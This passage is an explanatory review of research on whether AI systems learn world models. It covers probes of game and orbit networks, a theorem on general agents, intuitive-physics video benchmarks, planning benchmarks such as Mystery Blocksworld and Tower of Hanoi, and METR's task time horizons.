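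Then they added detours. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one, and the network had to find its way from there. The table shows how often it still produced a valid route to the destination.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random routes | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

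Vafa and colleagues attribute the collapse in the first row to an incoherent map. That is probably part of the explanation, but the network had also trained only on drivers who never went the wrong way, so the detours were a distribution shift. The second row also complicates their explanation, because that network failed the compression test half the time and still handled a great many detours. Telling different places apart seems to have mattered more here than recognizing the same place twice.

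The researchers also tested two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games did well on both tests and played nearly perfect games after detours. The version trained on about 112,000 championship games failed both tests and broke down as soon as the researchers forced a detour, although the two versions had looked similar under earlier methods. Whether a network learns a coherent model of the board evidently depends on its training data as well as its design. Good players avoid most legal moves, so their games leave out much of what a network would need to learn the rules.

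### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict the planets' positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on mass and distance, and his law also applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that can predict orbits has also learned such a law.

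Their test, the inductive bias probe, rests on the idea that what a learner concludes from a few examples reveals what it assumes. The procedure is:

1. Choose a world model to test for, such as the three states of the bottle.
2. Make many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the state. For example, label full and empty bottles 1 and half-full bottles 0, then use different labels in the next dataset.
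3. Train a fresh copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Compare the copies' answers on new histories.

If the network already represents the water level, its copies should nearly always give the same answer for two histories that end at the same level, and often give different answers for histories that end at different levels.

For the orbits, the researchers trained a network with 109 million adjustable numbers on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained copies of it on 100 small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

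In a more specific test, they trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, giving it the true force for 1 per cent of the positions in our own solar system. Its predictions for the other positions were poor. They also trained it on force strengths from thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. In five samples, the search found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not include distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law in all five samples, so the task was feasible.

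Othello networks also scored poorly, but the same study contains evidence in their favour. In a task that involved saying whether black or white had more discs, a network first trained on Othello games got 96 per cent right, compared with 75 per cent for one that started from scratch. It must have learned something useful about the board, even if it did not rely mainly on the board when it had only 100 examples. When the researchers trained networks to produce whole boards, the wrong boards often had exactly the same legal moves as the correct ones. Perhaps the networks had learned only as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move.

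Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the way the orbit network received its data explains much of its failure. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated them as separate words, so the network had to discover which bins were next to each other. It did so only roughly, and nobody can calculate a force correctly from distorted distances. Liu and colleagues gave small networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to stop errors from building up. Then they varied how many past positions the network could use:

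| Past positions available | How well a probe reads the ellipse (R²) | How well a probe reads the force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

A network given a long history of positions can fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler would have done. A network given only two positions has to compute how the planet's motion is changing, which depends on the force. The network with the long history made better predictions, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise.

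A network of this general type can learn to represent gravitational force, but training it to predict accurately doesn't ensure that it will. Liu and colleagues conclude that a real world model must capture the mechanism as well as predict. Their evidence comes from probes, which can find information that a network would not use on a new task. They also chose the two-position limit knowing that Newton's law needs no more, a hint that a scientist looking for an unknown law would not have.

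### When an agent must contain a model

Richens and colleagues approach the problem from the other side. They prove that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a next-state predictor, whatever its design. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and it is possible to get from any state to any other.
- The rules of the environment don't change over time.
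- The agent can see the full state and does not choose at random.
- The agent can pursue goals that consist of up to n steps in order, or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, for example, it does at least 90 per cent as well as a perfect agent.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem says that an outsider can estimate P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

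√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.7, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most √(0.42 ÷ 90), or about 0.07. If n rises to 10,001, the maximum error falls to about 0.007. An agent that can pursue longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model.

In the proof, a tester offers the agent bets. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70 per cent of pushes. The tester tells the agent to push the door 100 times and gives it a choice of two goals: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. The agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen. A competent agent picks "at most" when k is 90 and "more than" when k is 50. If the tester tries every value of k, the agent's choice will switch at around 70, which reveals the probability.

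The theorem does not cover an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be perfect even though its choices give no information about the probabilities of different results. For example, an agent that wants the door open now should push it whether pushing works 70 per cent of the time or 20 per cent.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removes two of the assumptions. This extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, if δ is below one half, and to agents that can't see the full state. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

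The theorem is a good argument that an agent can't be fully general without knowing how its environment works. But the agent "contains" a model only in the weak sense that the probabilities can be worked out from its choices. Richens and colleagues say this doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. A lookup table like Ned Block's, with the right action stored for every goal and situation, would also satisfy the theorem. The model doesn't have to be fully causal either. If two things always change together, the agent may succeed without knowing which one causes the other.

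Real systems rarely meet the theorem's condition of success on every goal. Richens and colleagues tested an agent that failed completely at some goals in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. A simplified version of their method still recovered the environment's rules with a low average error. Concluding from the theorem that a particular language model has a world model requires first showing that the model reaches a wide range of goals.

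### Evidence from larger models

Most of the networks in these studies are small and were trained on only one game, map or type of orbit. Large language models are trained on text about all of these things, and they may behave differently.

Vafa and colleagues' 2024 study tested eight language models on puzzles about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it usually gave different answers about what else could be true. Its compression score, which measures this kind of consistency, was 21 per cent, and the best model's was 53 per cent.

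The 2025 study gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 moments, with the strength of the force at ten of them. The models had to predict the force at the other moments, and mostly did badly. However, the instructions didn't identify the numbers as forces, so a model could have learned Newton's law perfectly and still not connected it to this task. The test also covered only five solar systems.

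More recent studies mostly examine what models write rather than their activations. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters can keep track of people and things in a story. This ability is close to what Marcus says language models lack, though a short story only tests whether a model can maintain such a record briefly.

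Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *World Agent*, tested how well eight models could keep a simulated world running. The models had to turn the events of a continuing story into correct changes to the world and predict what would happen next from partial information. Scores fell steadily as the researchers removed ready-made structure from the world, and every model was weakest at checking which events caused which. A model can apparently get individual changes right and still lose track of how they fit together.

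Language models can also write a world model as a program, as some agents did in ARC-AGI-3. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) compares such programs with reference versions. Of 134 valid programs for games, only 28 had exactly the same structure as the reference. The other 106 differed mostly through additions rather than omissions. They were not necessarily wrong, because the same game can reasonably be described in several ways. For more open-ended situations, ten of 11 programs by Claude included an element of chance, compared with one of 11 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

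GPT-6 Astra's notes in ARC-AGI-3 fit Marcus's definition of a world model well, because Astra kept them up to date as it played, but they are text outside the network. There is no reason to exclude them when assessing what the whole system can do, but finding out what the network itself has learned would require examining its activations.

None of these studies probed the activations of the strongest models of late 2026. Outsiders can't do this without access to a model's internal numbers, but they can still compare its answers after different histories. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) describes a 2025 benchmark in which language models must write out the exact board after a list of chess moves. A tester could give a model two lists that reach the same position by different routes, then ask for the board and the legal moves after each. A model that kept track of the game would give the same answers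 both times.

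## Models of the physical world that last over time

A list of chess moves is enough to work out the position on the board. Someone watching a kitchen has less information, because objects move behind other objects and there is no list of every movement. Understanding what is happening in the kitchen takes two abilities. Intuitive physics is practical knowledge of how objects behave, for example that they fall when unsupported. Persistence means keeping track of objects that are out of sight, such as a cup behind a cereal box. A system could have one ability without the other. For example, a video generator might make every visible ball bounce correctly but fail to keep track of balls that roll behind a sofa.

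### Possible and impossible clips

The experiments in which infants stared longer at a floating object used the violation-of-expectation method, which compares how long babies look at a possible event and an impossible one. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains how AI researchers apply the method to video models. The model predicts what comes next in a video, and the researchers measure the difference between its prediction and what the video shows, which they call "surprise". A model that has learned how objects behave should have a larger error on a clip of an impossible event than on a clip of a possible one.

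Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, test four principles with computer-generated videos:

- permanence: objects continue to exist when out of sight
- immutability: objects keep their shape
- continuity: objects move along unbroken paths
- solidity: objects don't pass through each other.

In every scene, something goes out of view temporarily, either because another object hides it or because the camera turns away and back. Each scene has four videos. For example, in one video a silver ball rolls down a path, hits a brick and changes course. In another, there is no brick and the ball rolls straight. The two impossible videos swap these outcomes, so the ball passes through the brick in one and swerves with no brick there in the other. A model whose error was always larger for swerving balls would get one pair right and the other wrong, scoring 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

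Three people judged each video, and Bordes and colleagues used the majority judgment. According to Meta's *Leaderboard*, there is a main set of 1,012 videos and a harder held-out set of 344, whose answers Meta keeps private.

| System | Tested | Method | Main set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2025 | judged one video at a time | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | answered a question about the video | 56% | 56% |
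| V-JEPA 2 | 2025 | prediction error | 58% | 56% |

By late 2026, two language models that also accept video did much better. GPT-6 Astra scored 77.4 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon 74.6 per cent on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard, as reported in *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Astra is 15 to 19 points behind people, depending on the human figure used. In the paper's own tests, V-JEPA 2 and its successor, which learn only by predicting video, still scored between 47 and 54 per cent, even though they had the easier task of comparing two matched clips.

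### A shortcut in the picture noise

An earlier test, the original IntPhys, seemed almost solved after a version of V-JEPA scored 98 per cent on it. Villar-Corrales and colleagues have since found a shortcut in the test. Its designers made each impossible clip by joining the start of one computer-generated video to the end of another. Each video has its own faint noise, a difference of one or two brightness levels out of 255, so the noise changes at the join.

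The researchers wrote a detector that looks only for a change in the background and uses no information about objects or motion. It picked out the impossible clip in 99.8 per cent of 6,480 pairs. They then copied pixels between the clips so that the noise no longer changed at the join. On the repaired test, one size of V-JEPA 2 fell from 87 to 69 per cent, and the researchers' own model fell from 99 to 71. Scores around 70 are well above chance, so the models had learned something about objects, but the near-perfect scores on the original test are poor evidence of intuitive physics.

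### What prediction error measures

Even without such a flaw, a large error may only mean that a clip is hard to predict. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, generated videos of a falling sphere with either a solid platform or a gap beneath it:

| | Sphere stops at platform height | Sphere keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | possible | impossible |
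| Gap | impossible | possible |

V-JEPA 2 had a larger average error when the sphere stopped, both over the gap and on the platform. The gap result alone would wrongly suggest that the model understood gravity, because on the platform it predicted the impossible event better than the possible one.

The researchers also used separate examples to choose an error level above which a clip would count as impossible. On new clips, this rule was right 54 per cent of the time and flagged about 69 per cent of the possible ones as impossible. In other videos, repeating a single frame so that nothing moved often gave a larger error than the original clip.

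The error may also be in the wrong part of the picture. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each violation became visible, then compared the error there with the error over the whole scene. They tested a small V-JEPA model on 150 pairs of clips, partway through its training on video from cameras worn by young children. The model got 66 pairs right by the usual whole-scene measure, but it got 19 of those wrong when only the error around the violation was counted. Another 24 pairs were right only by this local measure. The two measures agreed much more often by the end of training.

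A model could therefore have learned more than its prediction error shows. To check, Hristov and colleagues trained probes on V-JEPA 2's activations to tell possible from impossible IntPhys 2 clips. The probes were right about 58 per cent of the time, so the activations do contain information about which clips are possible, but little of it is easy to extract.

### Continuing a filmed experiment

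In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) test video generators with a benchmark called Physics-IQ. They filmed 66 small experiments, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, for eight seconds each. The model receives the first three seconds, or only the last frame of those three seconds, usually with a written description of the scene. It then generates the next five seconds, and a program compares the result with the real film.

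Three of the four measures compare where, when and how much movement occurs, and the fourth compares the pixels directly. For the first, suppose a real ball's movement touches 100 small areas of the picture and the generated ball's touches 80, with 60 in common. Together they touch 120, so the overlap is 60 ÷ 120 = 0.5. Even a perfect model could not be expected to score 1, because a real experiment never runs exactly the same way twice. The researchers therefore filmed each experiment twice. The two real takes overlapped by 0.68 on average, so a score of 0.5 is about 74 per cent of what is achievable.

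The best of eight systems in January 2025, a version of Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5 out of 100 overall. OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0, although its videos looked the most realistic. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was shown a real video and a generated one, it correctly picked the generated one 56 per cent of the time for Sora and 87 per cent for a version of Google's Lumiere. Across the eight systems, Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between how realistic the videos looked and how well they scored on physics.

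Eight systems are too few to rule out a correlation between visual realism and physical accuracy, and Sora lost points for cutting to new camera angles, which has little to do with physics. Individual videos are clearer evidence that realistic-looking footage can be physically impossible. In one experiment, somebody lowers a burning match into a glass of water. In the continuation by Runway Gen 3, each frame looks realistic, but a candle appears as the flame touches the water, and the match lights it.

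### Newer scores and a corrected test

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the benchmark in *Physics-IQ Verified* and found problems in 58 per cent of its test clips. Some descriptions were vague or wrong, and some clips included movement unrelated to the experiment. They rewrote the descriptions to give a person enough detail to predict the outcome without hinting at it. Such hints matter because, as *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out, a generated apple may fall only because the prompt said it would.

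On the corrected test, Grok Imagine Video scored 34.8, HunyuanVideo 1.5 scored 33.4 and Wan 2.2 scored 32.2. Cosmos 3 Nano, Sora 2 and P-Video scored between 25 and 29. All six systems were current in spring 2026. Each started from a single frame, which makes the task harder because a still picture doesn't show how fast anything is moving.

With the original descriptions and scoring, Sora 2's score fell from 42.8 in October 2025 to 12.7 in April 2026. The October figure comes from one run, but the drop is much larger than the usual variation between runs. The new descriptions raised the April score to 25.3, largely by reducing unwanted camera movement.

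As of June 2026, the highest score on the original version was 62.6. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) describes the method. A generator produces several continuations, and V-JEPA 2 helps to steer them towards plausible physics and choose among them. The generator must have been able to produce better physics than it usually did, so a low score partly reflects how the developers sample videos from it.

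V-JEPA 2 is useful here even though it was wrong about the sphere on the platform, because a model that misjudges some kinds of event can still improve the choice on average. It also compares continuations of the same scene, so differences in how hard scenes are to predict matter less.

### Physical laws or the nearest training case

In 2024, Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video models on simulated scenes that followed classical mechanics, to test whether the models learn physical laws or copy the most similar case from their training. Suppose a model has seen only slow and fast balls, then has to continue a video of one rolling at medium speed. A model that has learned the law will keep the speed constant, while one that copies will speed the ball up or slow it down. The models in the study predicted well within the range of their training, but outside it they tended to copy the nearest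 case. Making them larger did not solve the problem.

A few months later, Motamed and colleagues emphasized the more hopeful half of the result, that video models can learn specific laws from enough data. But they also found an apparent case of copying. When they gave Lumiere a video of a red pool table, it immediately turned the table green, the more common colour.

*World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that current generators have learned regularities, such as objects generally falling, but do not enforce physical laws as hard constraints. That standard is very demanding, and people with mistaken folk physics would fail it too. It is more useful to ask how much a scene can differ from the training videos before the predictions go wrong. Physics-IQ uses unusual scenes, such as the duck among the dominoes, for this reason, but it can't measure how much they differ from the training videos,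 because outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on. Kang and colleagues could measure this because they made all the training videos themselves.

### Predicting features instead of pixels

To avoid having to predict every pixel, Yann LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which Meta used for V-JEPA 2. During training:

1. An encoder network turns the visible part of a video into features, which are lists of numbers that summarize it.
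2. A second network, the predictor, estimates the features of the part that is hidden.
3. A slowly updated copy of the encoder, which receives the whole video, computes the actual features of the hidden part.
4. The training procedure adjusts the encoder and predictor to reduce the difference.

A model that generates a video of a tree in the wind has to draw every leaf, while a JEPA can leave the positions of the leaves out of its features and still predict that the trunk will stay in place. However, the encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every video the same features. Computing the targets with a slowly updated copy of the encoder helps prevent this.

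The evidence is mixed on whether a network learns more physics from the kind of training used for V-JEPA 2 than from generating video. In the study by Hristov and colleagues, probes of V-JEPA 2 scored 58 per cent, while probes of VideoMAE 2, which learns by filling in missing pixels, did no better than guessing. But *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that video generators did about as well as V-JEPA 2 and similar encoders in a comparable test on IntPhys 2, with all of them scoring between roughly 55 and 68 per cent.

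A robot can use either kind of model to plan. It predicts the result of many sequences of actions, compares each result with a picture of the goal, and chooses the sequence whose result is closest. A JEPA compares features, while a generator can produce a picture of each outcome. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that, after further training on 62 hours of robot video, the model could plan how a robot arm should grasp and move objects in places it had not seen. People supplied the intermediate goals, so the experiment tested short-range prediction more than long plans.

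Villar-Corrales and colleagues compared several models as planners in simulated houses. Their own model, AVJ-WM, predicts features in a single pass, while the diffusion models refine a noisy guess over several passes. The best models of both kinds did about equally well on goals two seconds away. When the goal was a picture of a place more than nine seconds away, AVJ-WM succeeded 39.6 per cent of the time and the best diffusion model 26.9 per cent. A smaller version of AVJ-WM took about 7 seconds to plan a short episode, and the largest diffusion model took 37 minutes.

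This is good evidence that predicting features can make planning much faster. The evidence that it produces better plans is weaker, because AVJ-WM had first trained on about 100,000 hours of video. Without that training, the smaller version succeeded at only 28 per cent of the two-second goals, while the best models exceeded 80 per cent. Some of the diffusion models also worked with features, so the comparison was not simply between features and pixels.

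The world models all failed nearly every time the goal was in another room. AVJ-WM reached 1.7 per cent of goals five to ten metres away. A system trained by trial and error in the simulator, which did not plan with a world model, reached about a quarter of those goals.

### Looking away and coming back

Some generators produce a world that a user can walk around in, so the user can easily check persistence by looking at something, turning away, and turning back to see whether it has changed. Google DeepMind's Genie 2, from late 2024, retained what was out of view for only about ten seconds, according to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025). Its successor, Genie 3, extended this to several minutes in August 2025. heise online's *Genie 3* describes a demonstration in which a character paints a wall and turns around, and the paint is still there when she looks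 back.

The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds* gives a shorter figure, with each new frame taking account of up to a minute of earlier detail. The two figures measure different things, since a world can stay consistent for several minutes if the user keeps returning to the same places. Both figures come from Google DeepMind. A demonstration proves that the paint can survive, but not how often it does.

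Paint on a wall is also an easy case, because the system only needs a stored picture of the wall. If the character turns away from a rolling ball, the ball should be somewhere else when she looks back, so the system has to keep calculating its motion while it is out of view. A thorough test would include both cases, vary how long the character looks away, and repeat each case many times.

Villar-Corrales and colleagues measured how long seeing a scene continued to improve AVJ-WM's predictions. They showed the model eight seconds of a scene, then up to 48 seconds of other footage, then the scene's continuation. For comparison, they replaced the first eight seconds with an unrelated recording. After a two-second gap, having seen the scene made the model's predictions four seconds into the continuation 10.6 per cent more accurate. After a 48-second gap, the improvement was 8.4 per cent. Similar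 models trained on ten-second clips lost the benefit once the scene was more than ten seconds in the past. The improvement could come from remembering the room's general appearance, so it doesn't show that the model kept track of particular objects.

The same researchers' IntPhys-X benchmark has a harder test based on the game in which a ball is hidden under one of three cups. The system first watches the cups change places, with a different sound for each kind of move. It then hears a new series of sounds without seeing the cups, and must choose the picture that shows where everything ended up. People were right 84 per cent of the time. None of the models tested, including Gemini 4 Argon at 50.8 per cent, did better than chance. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra.

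Argon may have failed because it didn't learn what the sounds meant. In an easier task, matching sounds to coloured lights, it scored only 66 per cent, while people scored 90 per cent. AVJ-WM also scored at chance on the cups task, although it could use a scene from 48 seconds earlier. The researchers suspect that it could remember the sounds but had not connected each one to a move. When they examined its choices, they found that it tended to predict sounds that had already played in the clip, whether or not they matched what was happening.

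## Planning over many steps

The planners in the simulated houses could often reach a goal two seconds away, but almost never one in another room. A longer task gives a system more chances to fail at making a plan, carrying it out or repairing it. Someone repainting a room has to plan to move the furniture out before painting, avoid slips such as missing the patch behind the radiator, and change the plan if the plaster turns out to be damp, perhaps by painting the ceiling while the wall dries. An unfinished room doesn't show which of these went wrong, and many tests of long tasks likewise don't show why a system failed.

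### How errors add up

Suppose a task has 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent of each other, the chance of finishing is

0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37

To have an even chance of finishing a 100-step task, a system needs a success rate of about 99.3 per cent per step (the hundredth root of 0.5). The table gives the same calculation for longer tasks.

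| Success per step | Chance over 100 steps | Chance over 1,000 steps | Length with an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.3% | 50% | 0.09% | 99 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets a system complete tasks about ten times as long. An improvement in accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent would be hard to notice on a test of single steps, but with it a system could usually finish a long task that it usually failed before.

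Yann LeCun has used this arithmetic to argue that a model that produces one word at a time will eventually go wrong. The argument assumes that nobody corrects the model's mistakes. If an agent checks each step and fixes 90 per cent of its mistakes, its error rate per step falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Its chance of completing 100 steps correctly then rises from 37 to 90 per cent, even though its first attempts are no more accurate.

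Checking helps less if some mistakes are irreversible. If a fifth of them can't be undone, the error rate per step is 0.2 per cent from those plus 0.08 per cent from the others that slip through, and the chance of completing 100 steps without an uncorrected error is 76 per cent. Mistakes in software are usually easier to undo than emailing a customer the wrong price, because a programmer can run tests and go back to an earlier version.

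### Blocksworld in disguise

PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues released in 2022, mainly tests how well a system makes plans. Its best-known problems come from Blocksworld, a toy world that AI researchers have used for decades. The solver has to plan how a hand that can hold one block at a time will rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern. Unlike a player of ARC-AGI-3, the solver receives all the rules at the start. A program checks the plan by carrying out each move.

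To test whether a model plans from the rules or relies on familiar text about blocks, the researchers also wrote a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld. It keeps the logic and replaces the words. Here is a plan for a problem in which block A is on block B and the goal is to have B on A:

| Ordinary version | Disguised version |
|---|---|
| unstack A from B | feast A from B |
| put down A | succumb A |
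| pick up B | attack B |
| stack B on A | overcome B from A |

An ordinary planning program does equally well on both versions, because it doesn't use the meanings of the words. Language models did worse on the disguised version. In 2023 GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and fewer than 5 per cent of the disguised ones. In 2024 Llama 3.1 405B solved 63 per cent of the ordinary problems and about 1 per cent of the disguised ones. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, then solved 98 per cent of the ordinary problems and 53 per cent of the disguised ones.

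The results for GPT-4 and Llama are hard to explain unless the models depended heavily on the familiar wording. o1-preview could hardly have scored 53 per cent on a problem about feasting and succumbing by recalling texts about blocks. Words with misleading associations might confuse a person too. But o1-preview did worse still, at 37 per cent, when the researchers used random strings of letters, which have no such associations. These strings may be hard to tell apart, so part of that drop could come from misreading them rather than from planning badly.

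o1-preview also solved only 24 per cent of ordinary problems that needed 20 to 40 moves. The arithmetic of errors can't account for this on its own. If the shorter problems took five moves on average, a constant error rate would predict about 89 per cent on problems of 30 moves (0.98<sup>6</sup>). The moves must have become harder to choose as the problems grew, as one would expect when an early move can block a later one.

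In the newest comparison of this kind with a strong model, from November 2025, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp gave GPT-5 new problems from several planning domains. It solved about as many as LAMA, a standard planning program. It still did worse when they disguised the names, though the drop was smaller than in earlier models. GPT-5 is well behind the leading models of late 2026, so they may not share this weakness.

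In nearly all of these problems, the solver knows the whole situation and nothing changes unless it acts. PlanBench includes a replanning task, in which something unexpected happens partway through, but most published scores are for making a plan from scratch.

### Apple's puzzles and the replies

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a pile of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, so five discs need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

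The reasoning models did better than ordinary language models on puzzles of medium length, but beyond a certain length both kinds solved none. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning was nearly perfect with five discs and failed with ten. Near the length at which they failed, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, though they had room for more. They failed at about the same length even when the prompt included the solution method, so they had trouble carrying out a method, whether or not they could devise one.

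Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed an AI model as a co-author. One of its objections was that the models ran out of tokens. Their limit was about 64,000, and if a move takes about ten tokens, the solution for 13 discs needs 82,000. This explains failures from about 13 discs upwards, but not the failure with ten, which needs about 10,000 tokens, unless the model used up its tokens by going through the moves several times beforehand. Lawsen also reported that models could write a correct program for 15 discs. This shows that they could produce the method, but they may have recalled it, since such programs are common on the web.

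His other objection concerned a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also present. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the study counted every answer as a failure. He is right that those cases should not have counted. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed with three pairs, a solvable case that takes only 11 moves.

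The study had no human comparison. A person who got 99.9 per cent of moves right would finish the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi about 36 per cent of the time, and the failures would not show that the person's thinking was an illusion. The river crossing result is more worrying, because the puzzle takes only 11 moves, which leaves little room for slips to add up. Claude may have seen far fewer solutions to this puzzle in training than to the Tower of Hanoi.

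### Following a plan for a million moves

Akshit Sinha and colleagues separated execution from planning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, published in September 2025. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then told them at every turn which numbers to add to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, yet models that were perfect on the first steps made mistakes later. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns.

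The researchers also found that when they put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, models made more errors on later turns, even though each new sum was no harder. For such models, multiplying together the same success rate for every step overestimates the chance of completing a long task without error. Reasoning models largely avoided this rise in errors, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single reply.

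In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning phase, to solve a Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. Each request contained only the current position, the previous move and the rule for choosing the next one, so no record of earlier mistakes could build up. For every move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other, discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format.

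Voting works surprisingly well here. If each answer is right with probability p, the wrong answers all agree with each other, and the system stops at a lead of k votes, then

chance of a wrong move = 1 ÷ (1 + (p ÷ (1 − p))<sup>k</sup>)

If the model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time (p = 0.99) and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win (k = 3), the chance of accepting a wrong step is about one in 970,000. Over the whole puzzle, that leaves a 34 per cent chance of success, which a lead of four votes would raise to 99 per cent. A lead of three was enough for Meyerson and colleagues because their model made mistakes on far fewer than one step in a hundred.

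The run shows that language models can carry out very long procedures without small errors adding up to failure. It is not evidence of planning, because people supplied the method and divided the task into single moves. Voting helps only with random errors, because if the model had misunderstood the rule, most of the votes would have gone to the same wrong move.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, so a two-hour time horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

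METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the task's length on a logarithmic scale. With t for the human time and h for the 50 per cent horizon, the curve can be written

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)<sup>b</sup>)

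where b sets how quickly success declines on longer tasks. For GPT-5, in August 2025, the 50 per cent horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80 per cent horizon was only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two figures give a b of about 0.81, and the rest of the curve follows:

| Human time | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
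| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The same curve reaches 99 per cent at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish horizons for that level, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and one broken task could change the result.

If an agent had the same chance of a fatal slip in every minute of work, its 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. For GPT-5 that would be 44 minutes, but the measured figure is 25. GPT-5's results over six attempts at each task are stronger evidence against a constant chance of slipping. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an even chance of success, all six would have the same result on only one task in 32. GPT-5 mostly failed these tasks because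 they included something it couldn't do, and only sometimes because it slipped.

### From two hours to twelve and beyond

Horizons grew quickly after GPT-5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. She had predicted in January that the record would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought her forecasts for software were much too cautious. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimates that horizons have doubled every 129 days since 2023, with a range of 104 to 158 days.

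The figure of 12 hours is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason is that the test has few long tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says the results increasingly depend on choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent.

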